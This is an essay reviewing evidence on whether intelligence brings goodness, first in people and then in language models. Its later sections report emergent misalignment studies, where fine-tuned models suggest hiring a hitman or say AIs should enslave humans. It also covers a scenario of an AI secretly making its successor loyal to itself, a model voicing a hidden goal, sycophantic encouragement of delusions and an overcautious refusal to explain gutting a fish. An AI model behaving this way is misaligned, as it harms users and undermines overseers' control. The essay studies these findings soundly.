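The link was about half as strong when comparing brothers as when comparing unrelated men. With a coefficient of −0.10, the rates for IQs of 85 and 115 would be about 8% and 3.5%, instead of 11% and 2%. Errors in the test explain part of this drop, because they matter more when comparing people with similar scores. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that for a reasonably accurate test, such errors would have reduced the coefficient for full brothers only to between −0.17 and −0.14, so something that brothers share must also have contributed to the original link.

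Comparing brothers can't show that intelligence causes the remaining difference. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so one may inherit both a lower IQ and a more impulsive temperament. In a 2006 study of 1,116 pairs of British twins aged five to seven, Karestan Koenen and colleagues estimated that genes affecting both traits accounted for the whole link between low IQ and antisocial behaviour in boys. The twins were too young to have convictions, and estimates like this depend on assumptions about how similarly parents treat twins. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that raising a boy's IQ would make him behave better.

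Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025) describes a newer study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. Those who scored higher on the test were again less likely to have convictions of their own, as were higher scorers in the wider population. The two studies used the same national registers and many of the same men, so the newer one isn't fully independent confirmation.

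Convictions also depend on getting caught. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and may be less deceptive under questioning. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in violent crime. For it to do so, violent men with an IQ of 115 would have to be only about a fifth as likely to be convicted as violent men with an IQ of 85. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested the idea directly in New Zealand in 1988. They found that teenagers who admitted to offences unknown to the police had IQs similar to those of teenagers with police records, and that both groups scored lower than teenagers who hadn't offended.

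Clever offenders may have a much bigger advantage in crimes such as fraud, where the victim may never find out. In 2012, Adrian Raine and colleagues found that 21 white-collar criminals were better at planning and mental control than 21 other offenders. The study was small and had no law-abiding group, so it doesn't show that these skills make people commit fraud. But an accountant who steals from her clients for twenty years needs to be organised. We learn little about people like her from studies of violent crime, even though her behaviour is a better test of trustworthiness than violence is.

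### Professors of ethics

Perhaps people need more practice in thinking about right and wrong, rather than more intelligence. Professors of ethics have had a lot of this practice. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) brought together 18 measures from their own studies, comparing ethicists' behavior with that of other philosophers or professors in other fields. Some results come from a survey, and the first row of this table comes from over 3,000 emails that the researchers wrote to look like messages from students.

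| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Said that regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Said they had agreed to donate their organs | 68% | 65% | 69% |

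The ethicists had stricter opinions but didn't clearly behave better. They were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat for dinner. Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, and they may have. But they were no more likely to reply to the survey when Schwitzgebel and Rust promised to donate $10 to charity in return.

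Two of the measures come closer to trustworthiness, because they involve small acts of cheating that would probably go unnoticed. Speakers and other participants at a philosophy conference were supposed to pay a registration fee, but the organisers didn't strictly enforce it. About 74% of those in ethics sessions paid, compared with 76% of those in other sessions. Among library books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. Students may have taken many of those books, so the difference is poor evidence that ethics professors steal.

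When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled nearly all the measures, ethicists behaved badly in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +0.8 percentage points, so any overall difference in these kinds of behaviour is probably small. The ethicists also didn't live up to their own opinions more closely. Their views and conduct correlated at 0.20, compared with 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

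Many of the professors also misjudged their own behavior. Those who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered an average of 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent, according to BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site. This is another reason to be wary of relying on what intelligent people say about how good they are.

Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose behaviour that was easy to count. Replying to emails and clearing away coffee cups are minor matters, and ethicists might be gentler with their children or braver under a dictatorship. The comparison tests whether expertise in moral reasoning improves the behaviour of people who are already intelligent, and on these measures it doesn't seem to. The comparison can't show whether intelligence itself makes people good, because professors in every field tend to be intelligent.

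Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later found much the same thing when they surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries (discussed in Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*). Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported eating less meat. Unlike the American ethicists, they weren't generally stricter in their opinions, and on some issues they were more lenient.

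Studying ethics can change behaviour, at least for a while. In a 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported assigning 1,332 American students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. According to campus restaurant receipts, the share of purchases containing meat then fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group but stayed at 52% in the charity group. The students read an article, discussed it and could watch a video about it, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments or something else had persuaded them. Even so, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between professors.

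Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist may conclude that she ought to give away a tenth of her salary, notice that none of her colleagues do, and give 3% with a fairly clear conscience. If he is right, learning more about morality will have little effect on people who are satisfied with being average, although it might have more if their colleagues learned the same things.

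### Prudence and honesty

Intelligent people tend to be somewhat better at waiting for a reward. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies, Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Such patience would help explain why the high scorers at Warwick resisted a quick gain of 2 points, and it may also help people stay out of fights, but it doesn't require any concern for the partner or the victim.

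Intelligence therefore seems to support the prudent parts of trustworthiness, which are foreseeing consequences, controlling impulses and keeping bargains that bring long-term benefits. These matter a great deal in ordinary life. A builder who expects to need recommendations will come back to fix a leak, even for a customer he dislikes. But by the strict definition, a trustworthy builder also wouldn't hide dangerous wiring behind the plaster, even if nobody would ever look. The die-rolling experiments and the truck drivers' game suggest that intelligent people may be slightly better in this respect too. However, some of the most consistently selfish people in the Tokyo study had high IQs, and professional ethicists were no more likely than their colleagues to pay a fee they could have avoided.

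## What training on human data can and cannot pass on

If intelligent people are a little more honest or patient than others, a language model might learn that link from people's writing. It could do so in two steps, one in each stage of training.

The next word that a model has to predict in pretraining often depends on who is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from an Anthropic model that had only been pretrained. In a short story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants it himself. The model finished the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Marks and colleagues call all the characters that a model can produce in this way "personas", including real people, fictional ones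 and earlier AI systems.

In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Some developers believe that a model learns little that is fundamentally new at this stage, but Marks and colleagues say that the evidence is mixed and that post-training probably can teach new behaviour. They cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found a pattern of internal activity distinguishing the Assistant from other characters. Helpful professionals were similar to the Assistant on this measure, and the pattern already existed before post-training.

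Suppose that people who write careful, correct answers online also tend to be considerate. A model that learns this will predict considerate text from a character who gives careful, correct answers, so training it to be competent might also make it somewhat kinder. A better predictor would copy this link more accurately but wouldn't strengthen it. If intelligence and compassion barely correlate in people, as most of the questionnaires suggest, then they would barely correlate in a perfect imitation of people. The link may be stronger or weaker in writing than in life, because editors remove rudeness from medical websites, while many novels have brilliant villains.

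A model can also learn to describe good people without being disposed to act like them. A more capable model is better at portraying all sorts of people, just as a more skilled novelist writes more convincing saints and murderers. Post-training and the conversation so far determine which character the model plays.

Post-training seems to change what a model predicts even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would get a simple probability puzzle, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, the coin came up heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many versions of this test, the same model before post-training typically favoured neither side. The preference looks more like a disposition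 than a description, though choosing a puzzle over mass poisoning requires very little compassion.

### Why a machine could miss the link

A link between ability and concern can be real among people and still fail in a machine. To see how, imagine that the link comes entirely from upbringing. Let U be how secure and educated a person's childhood was, A their ability and C their concern for others, all measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that

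A = 0.5U + a

C = 0.5U + c

where a and c stand for everything else that affects ability and concern, and are unrelated to U and to each other. The correlation between A and C is the average of A × C. Multiplying out gives 0.25U² plus some terms that average zero. Since U² averages 1, the correlation is 0.25, almost the same as the 0.26 for compassion that depended on Project Talent.

In this imaginary population, people who are four standard deviations above average in ability are on average one standard deviation above average in concern. Their childhoods tend to have been two standard deviations better than average, and half of that advantage carries over to C. Suppose an average person takes a pill that raises their ability by four standard deviations. The pill increases a but doesn't change U or c, so their concern for others doesn't change. Adding computing power to an AI is more like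 giving it the pill than giving it a better childhood.

Intelligence may also have some direct effect on conduct. When researchers compared Swedish brothers, about half the link between intelligence and violent crime remained. Still, a machine may lack several likely causes of human decency. People are looked after for years as children, and they depend on each other when they are ill or old. Neighbours remember who cheated them, whereas a model often begins a conversation with no memory of the last one. Its developer does have a reputation to protect, which is a reason to train it well. Most people also wince when they see someone else get hurt. Heylighen points out that language models have no vulnerable bodies and no drives of their own.

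Writing can pass on what these causes have produced. People have written down what hurts them, why they keep promises and how they apologise. A model can learn from thousands of accounts of bereavement that many widows like to hear their husband's name. This is cognitive empathy, or at least serves the same purpose. A model can also learn to respond as a kind person would, and that habit might be quite reliable. But we can't infer its reliability from human kindness, because the model would lack the things that keep people kind when they are tired or tempted.

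### Why the human trend can't be extended

A second mistake would be to extrapolate a weak human correlation to superintelligence. By that reasoning, if ability and compassion had a correlation of 0.25, a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability would be five above average in compassion, kinder than all but about one person in 3.5 million.

The trouble is that many different curves fit the human data almost equally well. Let x be ability, and compare these two predictions of compassion:

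| Ability (standard deviations above average) | 0.25x | 0.25x − 0.001x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

Within the range where nearly everyone falls, the two formulas differ by less than 0.03 standard deviations, which even a study of 160,000 people would probably miss. At 20 standard deviations, one formula predicts a saint and the other someone far more callous than nearly any human being. We have no particular reason to believe the second formula, but the data can't rule it out.

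It isn't clear what 20 standard deviations would mean. IQ scales compare people with each other, and only about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average, so beyond that there is nobody to compare with.

### Emergent misalignment

Some experiments offer evidence on whether good and bad traits go together inside language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

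Unexpectedly, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. In other answers it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues asked it each of eight open-ended questions many times and had another model judge the replies. About 20% were misaligned, meaning clearly harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

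The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. When users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class, the model didn't become misaligned in the same way. Training on secure code didn't cause it either. A second dataset contained only sequences of numbers, often including 666 and 911, that a model had produced under instructions to be "evil and misaligned". Training on these also led to misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data.

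Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Their idea resembles the way a detective updates a list of suspects, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose that the model begins with 98% of its expectations on a competent, decent assistant, 1.5% on a careless one and 0.5% on a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters would slip a security flaw into a piece of code 2%, 50% and 90% of the time. Multiplying each starting figure by the chance of a flaw, and rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives:

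| Character | At the start | After one flawed answer | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and decent | 98% | 62% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 24% | 34% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 14% | 66% |

The malicious character would also recommend a hitman, so that recommendation becomes more likely too. If the user asks for flawed code, however, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the percentages hardly change. This fits the control experiment well. Marks and colleagues warn that it is probably too strong to treat training purely as this kind of updating.

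Weaker models showed almost no emergent misalignment, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. This is the most awkward finding for the hopeful claim about intelligence, because we would expect the opposite if ability protected a model's good character. One possible reason is that a more capable model is better at working out what kind of character the training data implies, and so generalises further towards that character, whether good or bad.

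Later evidence on this is mixed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on 13 datasets of this kind, and then tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a model that went from deceiving 50% of the time to 70% would score 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, a 14-billion-parameter model called Ministral had the highest score (0.57). Llama, which is five times as large, scored 0.31, while a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 0.20 and a tiny version of Gemma scored 0.22. There was no clear relation with size. Size isn't the same thing as ability, though, and OpenAI's models weren't in the comparison.

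The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method didn't reach much of Qwen3.8's unusual internal components, so this result may not mean that newer models have a more stable character. Gemma-4 scored only 0.08 overall but 0.43 on deception.

Llama's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by less than two percentage points on average, although it gave more muddled answers. So a small amount of training can remove much of a model's decency while leaving most of its skill. This result would count against the idea that a model reliably copies human goodness along with human ability.

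### Training a model to behave again

If training can easily make a model bad, perhaps more training can just as easily make it good again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, what the models said they would prefer to do, and how the models described themselves.

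These are the averages for the trivia models, where 0 is harmless and 1 is as bad as possible:

| Measure | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-description | 0.62 | 0.14 |

After retraining, the models mostly described themselves as good again and chose good intentions from a list, but their answers were still fairly harmful. This looks like a judgement-action gap in a machine, and it appeared mainly in the two smaller models. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so here greater size went with better recovery, though that model had also started out the most harmful.

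Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the worst, so their harmfulness scores are higher than a typical conversation would produce. If each answer had a 10% chance of being harmful, the worst of ten would be harmful 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The gap between these scores and a model's description of itself may partly reflect occasional lapses that the model leaves out, as people also do when they describe themselves.

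Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason for caution. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the harm, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round could make the model behave badly again. Much of the lasting protection had come from the difference in length, which makes it hard to believe that the model's character had changed deeply in either direction.

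### Stories about good and bad AI

A model learns from text what people are like and also what people think AI is like. Marks and colleagues worry that the text includes too many characters like the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When they started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded it for wanting paperclips, so it presumably picked up the idea from what people write about dangerous AI.

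In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such writing matters by pretraining four small models. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most of the writing about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

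Then they gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training. The invented documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

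| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much bigger effect than bad ones, and a bigger effect than removing the existing text. They often showed an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it, which may have taught the model more than leaving the subject out would.

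The benefit lasted after all four models had been through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one given ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one given ordinary text at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But bad examples did lasting damage in some versions where they came late in training.

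These results support the idea that text can pass on good behaviour, but not that intelligence produces it. The four models had the same design and similar abilities, and differed in about 1% of their training text. The model trained on good examples scored about four points lower than the ordinary one on a set of ability tests, so it was, if anything, slightly less capable.

The study's models were small and far behind the best ones available, and they only had to pick one of two written answers. Picking the better answer may show only that a model has learned what a well-behaved AI is supposed to say. Tice and colleagues also tested whether good examples protected a model from emergent misalignment, and found that they didn't. A small amount of bad training could still change a character formed from a huge amount of text.

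### Is there a direction for goodness?

An optimist can take encouragement from this. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it bad in general, then its bad traits must be connected, and presumably its good ones are too. Training it to do honest, careful work in a few areas might then make it behave decently everywhere else.

Researchers have looked for this connection inside the models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over harmful answers, subtract the average over harmless ones, and treat the result as a direction. Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers tends to make its answers more harmful, and removing it tends to make them less so. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared the directions from different kinds of bad training on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Most scored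 above 0.8. The optimist takes the opposite direction to be goodness and thinks training can find and strengthen it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that there is a single direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers used the insecure-code direction to correct the model trained on bad medical advice, it became *more* misaligned.

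Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment doesn't spread evenly. Before any bad training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of 822 ordinary user prompts were to those of the training data. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be after training (an average correlation of −0.73). Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by about half. They conclude that the model hasn't simply turned into an evil character, because models told to play one showed no such pattern. This is a good argument against a wholesale change of personality, but a weaker one against personas in general, because people also behave worse in some settings than in others.

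The results from Domingues and colleagues fall in between. Scores on the usual eight questions were a fairly good measure of how much a model's behaviour had worsened overall. But among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially in at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception. So bad traits tend to rise together, but someone who checked a model for toxic language could easily miss that it had started to deceive people.

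The connection may not even be a moral one. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports training models on odd but harmless preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on a liking for things like toilet humour. An earlier study had found about 4% after training on deliberately insecure code. Perhaps the model associates bad taste with bad people. Or perhaps almost any change from the normal Assistant character produces some nasty behaviour, in which case training might strengthen normality more than goodness.

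Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the optimist in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept emergent misalignment as mildly good news, because it suggests that developers may get more useful work out of fairly weak AI than they had expected. But they doubt that the direction inside the model represents real goodness. It may, for instance, give too much weight to whatever people generally approve of. They cite a model that refused, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish.

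An approximation like this can work well until it is used to search through a very large number of options. Suppose a model scores each possible action, and the score is the action's real goodness plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. If both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any high score is real goodness, and the highest-scoring action is still a good choice. But a few rare actions might have errors so large that they get the highest scores without being good. Someone who compares ten actions will probably never meet one of these, but a superintelligence that compares trillions will find them and rank them first. Yudkowsky once imagined an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

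This objection is strongest against a system that searches for the highest possible score. Decent people don't usually try to maximize a score, and a model that imitates them needn't either. Nobody has pushed a model's idea of goodness to that extreme, so the experiments don't show what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about future systems is plausible, although the optimist has some evidence about present ones.

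Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has gone on to encourage them. They say the machinery that determines which persona the model adopts is what matters. Marks and colleagues are much more hopeful but take a similar possibility seriously. If a company trained a model to keep users talking for as long as possible, the model might learn to switch to whichever persona each user found most engaging. Each persona could be pleasant and indifferent to keeping users online, yet the system as a whole would behave as if it cared about that.

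Developers may also come to rely less on human writing. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game, by playing and being rewarded for winning, so they had no human characters to copy. If language models get more of their ability from such rewards, they may be less likely to keep the decency they picked up from people. Marks and colleagues think this could happen, but they hadn't seen their account of personas become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

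## Moral judgement and expressed compassion across AI models

Developers can change a model's character with a fairly small amount of training, but that doesn't settle whether the more capable models they release tend to be morally better. To find out, researchers can score many models on both capability and some moral measure, then check whether the two scores rise together, much as psychologists do when they compare people.

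Many models are larger or newer versions of each other, though, so they aren't independent samples in the way unrelated people would be. The companies that can afford the most computing power can also afford the most post-training, so any correlation could result from their greater resources. The comparison is still worth making, because it would count against the hopeful claim if more capable models did no better.

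### Building a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for an earlier generation of models. They suspected that many AI "safety" tests measured capability, which would let a company advertise a more capable model as a safer one.

To calculate a single capability score for each model, they first took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then added up each model's results, using principal component analysis to choose weights for the tests that made the totals vary as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These totals were the capability scores. They captured about 71% of the variation in the results, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do on mental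 tests.

Next they ranked the models on capability and on each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a moral test. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

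These are some of the results, with every test scored so that higher is better:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises what people consider wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It rejects common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

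Capability correlates with ETHICS scores about as strongly as SAT mathematics scores correlate with those on the ACT, a similar test. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more capable of two models would do better on ETHICS about 81% of the time. No study of intelligence and kindness in people has found a correlation nearly this strong. But ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, and we would expect more capable models to be better at this. A low score on TruthfulQA doesn't necessarily show dishonesty, because a model can fail by repeating a popular myth it has learned as fact.

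The other two tests come closer to measuring behaviour, and the more capable models did worse on them. By the same calculation, the more capable of two models would be the less sycophantic one only about 26% of the time. In the adventure games, scores didn't differ much between models, so that result is less worrying than it looks. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of a model's inclinations may not, but they warn against assuming this without checking each test.

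The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide spread of ability tends to strengthen correlations. The figures might differ for the far more capable models released since 2024.

### Agreeing with people about whom to save

ETHICS has an answer key, so it is less useful for dilemmas that divide decent people. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, asked volunteers whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone, and collected 40 million decisions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 models and model versions on similar dilemmas. They had between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

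Most of the models judged 10,000 scenarios. Slower ones, which reason at length before they answer, judged 5,000. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the possible victims were young or old, were humans or pets, and were crossing the road legally. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the chance that a model would spare someone, averaged over all the other factors. This gives nine numbers for each model (m) and nine for the human volunteers (h). The distance between them is

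D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²).

A model that matched people on seven factors and was off by 0.3 and 0.4 on the other two would have a distance of 0.5. A lower distance means closer agreement, so a negative relation between distance and model size supports the hopeful claim.

The study found this pattern, with a correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. The best-fitting curve made D proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. On this curve, making a model ten times larger reduces its distance by about 21% (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

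Extended reasoning also helped, mostly in small models. According to the coefficients, it reduces the distance by about 30% in a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% in one with 100 billion, but makes almost no difference in one with a trillion. Perhaps smaller models have to work out step by step what the largest can already do without extended reasoning.

Takemoto mostly chose models already trained to follow instructions, so the study can't show whether size would have the same effect without post-training. He found no sign that newer models agreed with people more closely than older ones of the same size. This is only weak evidence against improvements in training as the explanation, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The study also relies on outside estimates of the sizes of the GPT and Claude models.

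A bigger problem is that agreeing with people isn't always good. The volunteers tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and athletic people over large ones. A model that matched these preferences more closely would get a better score, but few of us would call it more compassionate.

### Giving principled reasons

The Moral Machine records choices but not the reasons for them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

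Of the models' answers, 86% were rated at stage 5 or 6. Kasat and colleagues use estimates that place only about 20% of people at those stages and about half at stage 4. Larger models tended to score higher (ρ = 0.52), but with only 13 models this is borderline evidence of a real trend. The differences were also small. Average stages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00, and even Ministral 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, averaged 5.17.

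This weakens Thompson's case that a superintelligence would be kind, which relies on GPT-4's high score on a test derived from Kohlberg's work. If one of the smallest models can also argue from rights and principles, then arguing that way is poor evidence of great intelligence and even weaker evidence of goodness.

Kasat and colleagues also report that "no individual capability dimension reliably predicts moral stage". These "capabilities" are features of the models' answers, such as the number of sentences, and 13 models are far too few to separate the effects of eight such features. The result therefore doesn't show that capability and moral reasoning are unrelated. In the same paper, the density of meaning in a model's answers correlates with its moral stage at 0.61.

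The paper's main argument is that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". Part of its evidence is that the models gave equally high-minded reasons whatever the dilemma, with averages between 5.28 and 5.61, and that some models chose actions that didn't seem to fit their reasons.

The second piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because part of the analysis treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. Kohlberg's stages allow either verdict, so a model can appeal to the druggist's rights and tell Heinz not to steal without contradicting itself. The models' verdicts also did depend on the dilemma. For example, nearly all the models broke the rule in the dilemma about stealing food and followed it in the one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. We also shouldn't expect a model to repeat human development, because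 one trained on a large amount of moral philosophy doesn't need to start with reasoning based on punishment.

It is still reasonable to guess that the models are repeating the language of moral reasoning without doing the reasoning ("ventriloquism"). Kasat and colleagues accept that they can't prove this from the models' answers alone, and that reasoning at Kohlberg's highest stages closely resembles what companies reward models for writing.

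### Drifting away from public opinion

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used it to compare 21 models with a representative sample of Americans. The models rated, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short scenes. In one scene about care, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

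On average, the models judged unkindness, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and judged disloyalty, disobedience and offences against sanctity less harshly. Kirgis also found that nearly every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones.

This drift is in the same direction that Singer's escalator of reason should take people, towards impartial concern for suffering and away from loyalty to their own group. But models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, which suggests that the company's training strongly influenced them. Kirgis suspects, for example, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage.

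The evidence for the drift itself is thin. Kirgis plotted the models' answers on a two-dimensional map and saw that the more capable models were generally further from the human point. He didn't score the models' capability or calculate a correlation. He calls the results preliminary, which seems right.

### How the results fit together

Larger models came closer to people in the Moral Machine and apparently moved further from them on moral foundations, while their Kohlberg stages hardly changed. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things:

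| Measure | What it compares | Pattern in larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model's judgements with accepted answers | Much better |
| Moral Machine | How the model and volunteers weigh lives | Slowly closer to people |
| Kohlberg stages | The model's reasons with a scale of principles | Slightly higher, from a high start |
| Moral foundations | How the model and Americans rate misdeeds | Apparently further from people |

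A woman who leaves her village for university may come to agree with her old neighbours that a car should hit one pedestrian instead of five, but come to care less than they do about whether somebody makes fun of his employer. The two comparisons also involved different people, a worldwide crowd of internet volunteers in one and a sample of Americans in the other.

Neither kind of distance measures goodness. A model that matched public opinion perfectly in a slave-owning society would have approved of slavery, and a morally better model would have been further from the average. If people today are also wrong about something important, closer agreement with them could make a model worse on that question. But a model may also disagree with us because it is wrong, and we can't tell from the distance alone which is the case.

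ETHICS gives the clearest evidence that moral scores rise with capability, but it is also the test that most obviously measures knowledge. We need a different kind of study to assess compassion.

### Do people find AI compassionate?

Most research on this question compares AI with people, not many models with each other. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

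GPT-4 was compared with people who were fairly good at writing compassionate replies. In the first two experiments, the researchers asked ten people to write replies and used only the five who wrote the best ones. In the other two, the writers were trained volunteers from crisis helplines in Toronto. GPT-4's replies were still rated more compassionate in all four experiments. In the third, they averaged 4.08 for compassion, compared with 3.47 for the crisis volunteers' replies. The difference was greater for bad experiences than for good ones.

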